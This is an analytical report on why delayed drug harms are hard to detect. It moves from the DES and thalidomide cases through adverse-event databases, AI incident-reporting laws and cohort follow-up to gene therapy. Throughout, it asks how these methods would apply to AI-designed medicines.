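A study like this can estimate how many times DES multiplied the risk, but not what share of exposed daughters will fall ill, because the researchers decided how many healthy women to include. Suppose a population contains *N*₁ exposed women with risk *r*₁ and *N*₀ unexposed women with risk *r*₀. The ratio of exposed to unexposed women will be *N*₁*r*₁/*N*₀*r*₀ among the cases and, for a rare disease, close to *N*₁/*N*₀ among the controls. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives *r*₁/*r*₀, the relative risk. (A matched study uses the same reasoning with a slightly different calculation.) In Boston no control was exposed, so the estimate was infinite, which means the study was too small to measure the size of the effect. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero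 to Diethylstilbestrol*, later found four cases among about 4,650 exposed women, where national rates predicted 0.1. That is 39 times the background rate, with a plausible range of 15 to 104.

The study left open the possibility that troubled pregnancies, rather than DES, caused the cancer. Doctors gave DES to women who had bleeding or previous miscarriages, and the patients' mothers had also reported more of both than the controls' mothers, though the difference was smaller than for DES. Later work on a much larger collection of cases found no link between bleeding in pregnancy and the cancer, which makes that explanation unlikely.

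### Why eight cases were enough

IARC attributes the strength of the early evidence mainly to the extreme rarity of the cancer in young women and to the fact that most of the patients had been exposed to a drug that few mothers took. If half of all mothers had taken DES, chance alone would produce at least seven exposed patients in a group of eight about one time in 28, and few regulators would act on evidence that weak.

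The researchers also needed to find out what had happened some 20 years earlier. They could interview the mothers, and many hospitals still had their obstetric records from the 1940s and 1950s, which later studies used to confirm who had taken DES. Interviews alone are less reliable than records, because a mother whose daughter has cancer may search her memory harder than one whose daughter is well, and because doctors of that period did not always tell women what they were prescribing.

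The same method gave a much less certain answer for the women's sons. Several case-control studies examined whether DES had caused testicular cancer, and most relied at least partly on mothers' memories. Three found possible evidence of a link and two did not. A study that used medical records found seven cases where 3.4 were expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Testicular cancer is a common cancer among young men, so a few extra cases are hard to notice. IARC judged that the question would probably remain unanswered because the sons had passed the age of highest risk, although a later meta-analysis suggested an increase.

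Within months, researchers using New York State's cancer registry confirmed the link in daughters. They identified five more patients, all of whose mothers had taken synthetic oestrogens, and compared them with eight controls, none of whose mothers had. Late in 1971 the FDA issued a bulletin against prescribing DES in pregnancy. Herbst's registry of patients held nearly 500 cases by 1981 and about 700 by 2014. Many DES daughters sued the manufacturers.

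### Thalidomide and the cost of latency

Thalidomide also harmed children in the womb, but its effects were visible at birth. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects, including missing or shortened limbs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the defects to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. Finding the link took four years, even though the defects were striking and normally very rare.

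Comparing the two drugs gives a rough estimate of how many more women were exposed because the harm from DES took years to appear. If 4.8 million American women took DES over 25 years, about 190,000 started each year. If the harm had been visible at birth, up to nine months later, about 140,000 women would have taken the drug before the first affected child was born. The youngest patient in the Boston cluster was 15, and at the same rate nearly 2.9 million women would have taken the drug over 15 years.

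Latency also separated the doctors who saw the harm from those who had prescribed diethylstilbestrol. McBride had given thalidomide to his own patients and then delivered their babies, but a gynaecologist treating a 17-year-old girl in 1967 had no particular reason to ask what another doctor had given her mother in 1949.

### If DES had caused a common cancer

About one in eight women develops breast cancer, according to an American Cancer Society figure cited in *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* (Eve, Fervers and colleagues, 2020). A drug that slightly raised this risk would not produce a cluster of cases that looked unusual.

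DES seems to have raised the risk of breast cancer in the mothers who took it. A 1978 analysis of the women in Dieckmann's trial found no increase in breast cancer, but a 1981 analysis of the same women found about twice the expected rate. A larger study compared 2,864 women who had taken DES with 2,760 who had not and found a 35 per cent increase. Its report, *Breast cancer in mothers prescribed diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy. Further follow-up*, called the increase modest and ruled out a doubling of risk over 30 years or more.

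Eight patients would have been too few to detect a 35 per cent increase in breast cancer risk. If 1.5 per cent of women had taken DES and it raised their risk by that much, about 2 per cent of breast cancer patients would have taken it, and there would be an 85 per cent chance that none of the eight had. A case-control study would need around 10,000 patients and as many controls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and no doctor would have had a reason to start one.

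The evidence that DES causes breast cancer in daughters has weakened over time. Hoover and colleagues (2011) estimated that 3.9 per cent of exposed women developed it between the ages of 40 and 55, against 2.2 per cent of unexposed women. After adjustment, the risk was 1.82 times as high, but with only 82 cases the plausible range ran from 1.04 to 3.18. A later follow-up of the same American groups, *Prenatal diethylstilbestrol exposure and cancer risk in women* (2017), put the ratio at 1.05, although the exposed women still had 17 per cent more breast cancer than the general population. In *Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol*, Boekel, Verloop and colleagues (2025) followed 12,249 exposed Dutch women and found essentially no difference from either the general population or 2,070 unexposed sisters. DES probably causes little or no extra breast cancer in daughters. A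 small increase after high doses remains possible, because the excess in the 2011 study was mostly among women with tissue changes that indicate heavy, early exposure.

The daughters also suffered common harms, which affected far more of them than the cancer did. The figures below are Hoover and colleagues' estimates of the share affected by age 45, or by age 55 for the cancer.

| Outcome | Exposed daughters | Unexposed women |
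|---|---|---|
| Infertility (a year or more of trying without success) | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Ectopic pregnancy, among women who had been pregnant | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Clear-cell cancer of the vagina or cervix | 0.1% | no cases |

Among 1,000 exposed daughters, DES would account for about 178 cases of infertility and one or two cases of the cancer. The women reported the pregnancy problems themselves, but biased memory is unlikely to explain the results, because the ratios were similar for events that happened before the women learned of their exposure.

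Clinical studies found these problems only after the cancer had drawn attention to the daughters. A doctor who sees an infertile woman of 30 can think of dozens of explanations more likely than a pill her mother took. If DES had caused every problem in the table except the cancer, its harm to the daughters might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Ageing daughters and a third generation

Some daughters have developed clear-cell cancer in middle age, although doctors first thought of it as a danger of youth. These cases became harder to track just as they began to appear, because fewer doctors reported patients to Herbst's registry after HIPAA, a US medical privacy law, took effect in 2003.

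White and colleagues avoided this problem by using general cancer registries that cover 91 per cent of the US population. They counted clear-cell cancers among women born from 1947 to 1971, when DES use was highest, and calculated how many cases would have occurred at the rates for women born earlier.

| Age at diagnosis | Observed cases | Expected cases | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 135 | 39 | 3.42 (0.93–28.52) |
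| 45–49 | 186 | 58 | 3.23 (1.09–15.82) |
| 50–54 | 217 | 112 | 1.93 (0.96–4.53) |
| 55–59 | 154 | 161 | 0.96 (0.59–1.64) |
| 60–64 | 112 | 62 | 1.81 (1.03–3.41) |
| 65–69 | 64 | 45 | 1.41 (0.91–2.22) |

The registries do not record who was exposed, so the study had to treat every woman born in those years as possibly exposed. Only a small fraction were, which dilutes the effect. If a share *f* of the women were exposed and their risk was *R* times the normal risk, the ratio for the whole generation would be 1 + *f*(*R* − 1). With 3 per cent exposed, a ratio of 1.81 would mean a 28-fold risk for the exposed women. But the signal is weak on its own, because the ratio could also reflect anything else that changed between the generations and most of the ranges include 1.

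The Dutch study is more convincing because its researchers knew which women had been exposed. Boekel and colleagues found vaginal cancer at about eight times the expected rate among exposed women in their sixties, though the range was 1 to 30. The absolute risk is small. Boekel says in the Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of breast cancer found in DES daughters* that of 1,000 DES daughters aged 50, no more than one is likely to get vaginal cancer before 65. Dutch doctors advise screening until 60, and the researchers want them to consider raising that limit.

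Experiments in mice suggested that DES might also harm the grandchildren of women who took it. Titus, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, surveyed 964 daughters of women exposed in the womb and 529 daughters of unexposed women. They also asked the mothers about cancers in all their children, about 8,600 people. Neither source showed a clear excess. In the mothers' reports, the overall cancer rate among grandchildren in exposed families was 0.97 times the rate in unexposed families, with a range of 0.65 to 1.45.

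An earlier survey, described by IARC, looked more alarming because it found two ovarian cancers among 463 granddaughters, where national rates predicted 0.14. This resembled the start of the Boston cluster, but it did not grow as that one had. By 2024 the granddaughters in exposed families had reported no ovarian cancers and four borderline ovarian tumours, which are less dangerous, against one in the smaller comparison group. That difference could easily be chance. Only about half the mothers had passed on their daughters' contact details, and 84 per cent of the daughters were under 30 when they joined. Titus and colleagues call for more follow-up, since most cancers come later in life.

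### When an alert doctor can find a late harm

The Boston discovery depended on a disease so rare that seven cases in a few years stood out, and on the patients coming to the same hospital. The rates of DES use for 1959 to 1965 show how much the place mattered. Among 100,000 girls born where 1.5 per cent of mothers took DES, 1,500 would be exposed and two or three would develop the cancer. Where 0.06 per cent of mothers took it, 60 girls would be exposed and probably none would develop the cancer. It also helped that few other women had taken the drug, that the patients' mothers were alive, and that one of them asked whether DES could have caused her daughter's cancer.

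AI-designed medicines will meet some of these conditions and not others. A drug's biology determines whether it causes a rare disease or a common one, regardless of whether AI designed it. One example is zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill under FDA review. The long-term risks of related drugs include heart attacks and cancer, and a doctor would not find a few more cases of either unusual among middle-aged patients. If the pill instead caused an almost unknown tumour in young adults, doctors would have a good chance of noticing. Electronic prescription records, if they were kept, could also be better evidence than a mother's memory.

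A harm that took 15 years to appear would be harder to detect with rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, because most patients would die of the disease long before then. Fifteen years after taking the new Chinese COVID-19 pill, people may have forgotten that they were once treated with it. If any of these drugs harmed a child in the womb, the exposure would be recorded in the mother's file, which the child's doctor might never see.

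A flaw shared by several AI-designed drugs would be especially hard to detect with a study like Herbst's. Suppose that one design system had produced seven drugs that all caused the same rare tumour, and that each of seven patients had taken a different one. The study would find seven drugs, each taken by one patient and no controls. Even if a drug were harmless, there would be a one-in-five chance that its only user was the patient rather than one of her four matched controls. Researchers would see the pattern only if they knew that the seven drugs had a common origin.

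## Reporting systems for drug side effects and AI incidents

If the seven DES patients in Boston had gone to seven different hospitals, each doctor would have seen only one strange case. Drug regulators try to solve this problem by collecting reports of suspected side effects from across a country in one database. The European Union and two American states have passed laws that require companies to report some AI incidents, but these laws would cover few of the delayed harms that an AI-designed product could cause.

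### From a report to a signal

In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report suspected harm from a drug to the FDA. Drug companies must report it, and they have 15 days to do so if the side effect is both serious and missing from the drug's label. The reports go into a database called FAERS, which outside researchers can also search. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the FDA can use the database to watch for risks without specifying them in advance.

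Coders first translate each report into standard terms, so that one doctor's "heart attack" and another's "myocardial infarction" count as the same event. Software then flags drugs that are reported with a particular event unusually often, and medical reviewers read the reports for each flagged pair. They check whether the symptoms began after the patient started the drug, whether they went away when the patient stopped, and whether another illness could explain them.

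Most side effects go unreported, and FAERS does not show how many people took a drug without having any. Analysts therefore cannot use it to calculate the risk of a side effect. They can only compare reports on one drug with reports on all the others.

### The reporting odds ratio

A common way to make that comparison is the *reporting odds ratio*. The analyst sorts every report in the database into four groups.

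| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug under study | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

The ratio is

(*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc*.

A ratio of 1 means the event makes up the same share of the drug's reports as of reports for other drugs. To get a 95 per cent confidence interval, the analyst divides the ratio by e raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) for the lower limit and multiplies it by the same number for the upper limit.

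Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of which concern one drug. The table compares a rare event, such as liver failure, with a common one, such as a heart attack.

| Event | Reports on the drug | Reports on other drugs | Expected on the drug | Excess | Reporting odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 99,000 | 2 | 18 | 10.1 (6.3–16.0) |
| Common | 38 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 99,000 | 20 | 18 | 1.9 (1.4–2.7) |

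The excess is 18 reports in both cases, but only the rare event is hard to overlook. Some screening rules flag any pair whose range lies entirely above 1 and would catch both. Others require a ratio of at least 2 and would miss the heart attacks. Even if the software flagged the heart attacks, a reviewer could easily attribute a ratio of 1.9 to the patients' age or weight.

The ratio is calculated from reports, not patients, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by ten. If the drug also caused nausea and 1,000 patients reported it, *b* would rise from 980 to 1,980 and the ratio for liver failure would fall from 10 to 5, although the drug would be no safer for the liver. Publicity can raise the ratio, because after a newspaper story about liver failure, doctors may report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

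### How latency weakens the reports

These examples assume that doctors report late harms as readily as quick ones, which is unlikely. A doctor has to suspect the drug before reporting it, and a patient who develops a tumour 15 years after taking a pill may not mention the pill. If doctors reported the excess cases only a tenth as often as they would for a quick harm, about two of the 18 excess reports would remain. The ratio would fall to about 2 (range 0.7 to 5.4) for the rare event and to 1.1 (range 0.7 to 1.7) for the common event, and chance could explain either result.

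The reviewers' checks are also weaker for delayed harms. If a rash clears up when the patient stops taking the drug, that is useful evidence that the drug caused it, but this check can't be used for a tumour found ten years after the last pill. The order of events also proves little, because almost any illness in an old patient began after they started taking the drug.

If several AI-designed drugs shared a flaw, they could also make one another look normal, because the formula compares each drug with all the others. If other drugs from the same design software raised the comparison group's liver-failure reports from 200 to 600, the ratio for the drug in the example would fall from 10 to about 3.3. An analyst who knew which drugs came from the same software could leave them out of the comparison group, but the FDA has no reason to record that in FAERS.

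Some researchers investigate possible side effects themselves in addition to collecting reports. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that has investigated individual cases since 1998. It found side effects of cancer drugs and blood thinners that both clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed. Such investigators can ask about exposures from years earlier, as Herbst's team did in Boston, but someone must first notice an unusual case.

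### When safety problems come to light

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of how long safety problems take to surface. It covers all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and counts withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety communications to doctors or the public. By early 2017 there had been 123 of these events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 of the products (32 per cent).

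Among the affected products, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Products with accelerated approval, which often rests on a surrogate endpoint, had about twice the rate of events. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027 and a serious unexpected problem appears after the median interval, that will be in mid-2031.

The 4.2 years is the time until the FDA acted, which can be much longer than the time a drug takes to cause harm. A drug that damages the liver within a week could still go four years without a warning if the damage is rare and reports accumulate slowly. The study also followed the typical product for less than 12 years, so it was very unlikely to find a harm that takes 15 years to appear. It would have recorded no safety problem with DES, because the FDA issued its bulletin 24 years after approving the drug for preventing miscarriage. The study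 does show that much is still unknown at approval, even about harms that appear sooner.

### Who must report AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms someone or something, or nearly does. Laws in Europe and America require reports of some incidents, mostly from the companies that build the systems.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
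|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 10 for a death | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
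| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 2027 |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The timeline has no separate date for Articles 72 and 73, but both concern high-risk systems and can have little practical effect before the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

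Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime. The code of practice has a similar provision for general-purpose models. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither specifies a method for analysing the data.

In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI incidents. Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU AI Act's reporting duties reach, even when the harm is immediate. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

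### Whether a late harm would count

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no time limit. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to outcomes such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. If someone died 15 years after first taking an AI-designed pill, the death could therefore fit the wording.

The death would probably not be reportable, because the software that designed the pill is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives examples of high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a robot perform surgery. Medicines are not among the regulated products that the high-risk rules cover, and a pill contains no AI. The law also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development,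 "including their output". It is debatable whether commercial drug design qualifies for that exemption, but a company would have a reasonable case.

A long delay before a harm appears causes problems even for high-risk systems. The 15-day reporting period starts only once the provider knows of the incident. The duty to report also depends on a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which is the hardest thing to establish about a late harm. Providers must keep their technical documents for ten years after they put the system on the market, so if a harm took 15 years to appear, the provider could already have lawfully discarded them.

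Reporting requirements are more likely to cover AI used in public policy. Some AI systems that decide who gets essential public services are classed as high-risk, so a provider might have to report that its system had wrongly cut off a sick person's benefits. The requirements probably wouldn't cover a system that only helped officials draft the benefit rules, although a bad rule could harm far more people than a single bad decision.

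A chemist can use a general-purpose model to help design a molecule, so Article 55 and the code of practice may fit AI-designed products better. But they would lead to a report only if the model's provider learned that the molecule had harmed someone and that its model had contributed. The provider would also have to treat the case as an incident or malfunction, even though the model might have done exactly what the chemist asked.

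The two American laws, in California and New York, are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of one of a few listed kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. By comparison, a drug that injured 2,000 people one at a time over 20 years would exceed the casualty threshold but would not be a single incident. New York's act is similar in scope. Neither law requires the state to publish the reports.

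Reports of late harm from an AI-designed drug would therefore go mainly to FAERS and similar databases for medicines.

### Counting harms without knowing the exposure

Few of these legal duties produce public data, so researchers rely mostly on news stories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. Both tend to contain dramatic events that English-language newspapers covered, but few slow or widely spread harms.

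A rise in such counts could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations. An analyst starts with a precise question, such as how many harmful replies chatbots gave in a year to Americans who asked for help with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The analyst then estimates how total harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) changed from one period to the next, and assigns one of four labels based on the changes in exposure and in harm per exposure.

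| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the data are too poor, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable.

The incident databases were of little use for the chatbot question. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and some of the 12 were safety tests or general warnings. The researchers instead combined estimates of the number of American users with OpenAI's figures on how often its users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that harmful replies, which include failing to discourage self-harm, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

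Harm therefore rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 44 per cent. The researchers labelled the trend "Mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave this label a probability of 59 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for unclassifiable and 10 per cent for "Escalating".

The result is useful mainly as a demonstration. The whole fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's own measurements of its newer models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. The study also counted bad replies, a kind of surrogate endpoint, rather than injuries. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million bad replies led to self-harm, then or later.

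The method would need changes before it could handle a long latency. If the invented pill from the start of this report went off the market after 20 years, new exposures would drop to zero, but patients would keep falling ill for another 15 years. Comparing cases with new exposures in the same years would give the label "Concentrating", even though the pill had not changed. That label is supposed to prompt a search for why the harm has grown worse. An analyst could avoid this by comparing each year's cases with the exposures of 15 years earlier, but would need to know the latency first. Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst choose the periods and accept that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm.

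### Testing news reports against mandatory ones

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems for which news-based incident data can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the total miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the news-based AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

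The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the official reports recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from each source. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have given 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was

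(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 54 per cent of months the database contained no incident at all, while the official reports always contained at least one.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. California counts collisions too minor to make the news, and the database included some incidents from outside the state and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, policymakers who had only the news-based data would have had a poor picture of what was happening on California's roads. Car crashes are among the easiest AI harms to notice and attribute, so news stories are likely to be even less reliable for tracking an illness that appears 15 years after its cause.

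Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a statistical model, should interpret the incident data. They show how someone could read the individual news reports and notice that new companies had arrived on California's roads and one had left. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that experts would succeed elsewhere, because the researchers tested the idea on events they already knew about. They also found that incidents per million miles appeared to fall between late 2020 and late 2024, but the trend was small enough to be due to chance.

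They then applied the method to deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, for which no official count exists. They analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub and adjusted for public attention with Google search data. The adjusted figures rose sharply in March 2022, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. An earlier warning would be valuable, but the researchers found the March 2022 rise by looking back over the full record. An analyst in April 2022 might not have recognised it.

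Both parts of the study correct for delays between an incident and its report, which averaged 170 days for the cars. This correction can account for harms that have happened but have not yet been reported, but it cannot estimate harms that have yet to appear.

### Long-term effects in the American guidance

For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities. They sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring, from whether a system still works to whether it has large-scale effects on people, and listed the obstacles to each.

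Two of those obstacles are directly relevant to delayed harm. Organisations find long-term tracking costly because it requires extra record-keeping and lengthy observation. Incident reports are also badly suited to harms that are spread over thousands of people and not visible in any one of them. Participants also asked how to monitor over the long term instead of reacting to incidents, which Rao and colleagues list among the field's open questions.

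One participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" For an AI-designed drug, that would mean tracing an illness back to the design software, which the NIST document does not discuss. The document covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, not indicators of what happens in society. This scope made the project manageable, but it excludes drugs, organisms and policies once they have left the computer.

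Rao and colleagues recorded opinions and did not measure how often organisations fail to track long-term effects. Most participants presumably had an interest in monitoring, and the discussion focused on generative AI. The document is good evidence that specialists lack agreed methods, but only weak evidence of how much harm goes unnoticed as a result.

### Arguments over wider reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want the United States to set up a broader reporting system for AI, modelled on those for drugs, aircraft and computer security. They argue mainly that companies know much more than regulators about how their systems behave, and that tests before release cannot reveal everything that happens in use. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, adds that such a system could start small and would not necessarily need a new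 agency or heavy spending. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop go further and want governments to link data on incidents and effects with data on where people use AI.

A reporting requirement could bring regulators more reports than they can usefully review. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave 4 million harmful replies in 2025. If each had led to a report, a regulator would have received about 11,000 a day on that subject alone. Reporting also takes staff time, and small companies may find it hard to judge which incidents count. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore at first require reports of only a few clearly severe events and let people report lesser ones voluntarily.

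Requiring reports of severe harms and leaving other reports voluntary is a sensible way to start, but it suits sudden harms better than delayed ones. The early cases of a delayed harm may look like ordinary illnesses, and no one will know that they belong in the severe category until the pattern is clear. Until then, they would have to be reported voluntarily, and under-reporting is worst in the voluntary part of the system. The proposal to route AI incidents through existing systems, with cross-references between agencies, would help more. A drug regulator already accepts reports of ordinary illnesses, and it could learn from the cross-reference that AI was involved.

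Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a company that reports a harm may give evidence to people who want to sue it, reveal trade secrets to competitors or expose its users' private data. A partial answer is the confidential system NASA runs for aviation, which protects pilots from some penalties if they report mistakes and near misses. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies, with anonymised summaries of the reports for everyone else.

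If an incident summary omits the AI model's name and version to protect a company's secrets, nobody outside the agency can link harmful drugs that came from the same model. To make attribution possible, the agency would have to keep the full details for decades and let someone search them.

Even a complete set of reports would leave out people who were not harmed. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that, without usage figures for a system, a regulator cannot tell whether 20 reports reflect a serious danger or a very popular product.

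## Following exposed people for years

In a cohort study, researchers define a group of exposed people, follow them for years and record who falls ill, as Hoover's team did with the DES daughters. Unlike reporting systems, a cohort study also counts the people who took a product and stayed well, so researchers can calculate how often the disease occurs in the group and compare that with the background rate.

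### Person-years and expected cases

People join and leave a cohort at different times, so researchers add up the time each person spends under observation. One person followed for one year contributes one *person-year*, and people stop contributing when they develop the disease, die or drop out. A well-known analysis of smoking and stroke in the Nurses' Health Study followed 118,539 American nurses for eight years from 1976 and collected 908,447 person-years (Jiang and Colditz, 2026, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*). That is 96 per cent of the 948,312 person-years it would have collected if every nurse had contributed all eight years.

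Researchers next work out how many cases would have occurred without the exposure. They split the person-years by age and sex, multiply each group's total by the background rate for that age and sex, and add the results. Suppose that users of the invented pill contribute 20,000 person-years in their forties, 30,000 in their fifties and 10,000 in their sixties, and that the background rates of a cancer at those ages are 50, 100 and 200 cases per 100,000 person-years. The expected number is 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. If 84 users develop the cancer, the observed-to-expected ratio is 84/60, or 1.4.

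Following 15,000 people for one year after their first dose produces as many person-years as following 1,000 people for 15 years, but only the longer study could reveal a late harm. Researchers therefore also group person-years by time since first exposure. In the table, all 24 extra cancers occur at least 15 years after the first dose.

| Person-years counted | Expected | Observed | Ratio (95% range) |
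|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 84 | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
| Less than 15 years after the first dose | 50 | 50 | 1.0 (0.7–1.3) |
| 15 years or more after the first dose | 10 | 34 | 3.4 (2.4–4.8) |
| 15 years or more, if half the people have dropped out | 5 | 17 | 3.4 (2.0–5.4) |
| All, after the same losses | 55 | 67 | 1.2 (0.9–1.5) |

The last row shows how dropout can hide a late harm even when people leave at random. Losses accumulate over time, so they remove mostly late person-years, which contain the harm. The early years that remain then dilute the harm in the overall ratio. An analyst who looked only at that ratio, 1.2, would have no firm evidence of a problem.

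Losses distort the result more if sick people are more likely to leave, perhaps because they move in with relatives or stop answering letters, since observed cases then fall faster than expected ones. Continuing to count people who have left unnoticed is also a serious error. If half the late group had emigrated and the analyst still treated them as present and healthy, there would be 17 observed cases against 10 expected, and the ratio would drop from 3.4 to 1.7.

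### Fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapy

Gene therapy has the clearest rules for delayed harm of any medical product. Most gene therapies use a *vector*, often a disabled virus, to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Some vectors insert the gene into the cell's own DNA at a location that doctors don't control. If it lands next to a gene that controls growth, it can switch that gene on, and the cell may multiply for years before it becomes a cancer.

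*Gene therapy for the leukodystrophies* reports that six patients treated for a severe inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia in the early 2000s because the vector had inserted itself near genes that can cause cancer, and that the FDA halted that line of treatment. FDA advisers met three times in 2000 and 2001 to discuss long-term risks. In 2006, after the leukaemia cases, the agency advised companies to follow trial participants for up to 15 years.

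In the FDA's current guidance, *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), the recommended follow-up period depends on how a product could cause delayed harm.

| Product | Recommended follow-up | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that insert themselves into DNA | 15 years | Disrupting or switching on a gene |
| Genome editing | Up to 15 years | Unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA |
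| Herpes virus vectors | Up to 15 years | The virus can lie dormant and reactivate |
| Microbes that can settle in the body | Up to 15 years | A serious infection long after treatment |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors | Up to 5 years | Long activity, mostly without insertion into DNA |

The FDA bases follow-up on whether a product edits the genome, persists in the body, alters DNA or can become dormant, so a gene editor designed with AI would need the same follow-up as any other.

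Patients should have a physical examination at least once a year for the first five years. For the next ten, a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough. If the vector inserts itself into DNA, laboratories should also test for it in a suitable sample, such as blood, at least every six months for five years and then yearly, until they can no longer find it. If the descendants of a single altered cell begin to dominate, the laboratory should repeat the analysis within three months. These tests can reveal a problem before a tumour forms.

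The FDA also tells companies to make every effort to keep patients in the study. It suggests diaries, wallet cards with the investigators' contact details, and arrangements for patients' regular doctors to report illnesses. Researchers can ask for an autopsy if a participant dies.

This advice is not legally binding, but the FDA can require a 15-year study when it approves a product. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reports that the European Medicines Agency also recommends 15 years for vectors that insert themselves into DNA.

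### Blood cancers after Skysona

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brains of young boys. Doctors remove blood-forming stem cells from the patient, use a vector to add a working gene, and return the cells. The FDA approved Skysona in September 2022 for boys aged 4 to 17 and required a 15-year safety study.

| Date | Trial participants with a blood cancer |
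|---|---|
| Approval, September 2022 | 3 of 67 (4%) |
| Trial report, October 2024 | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| July 2025 | 10 of 67 (15%) |

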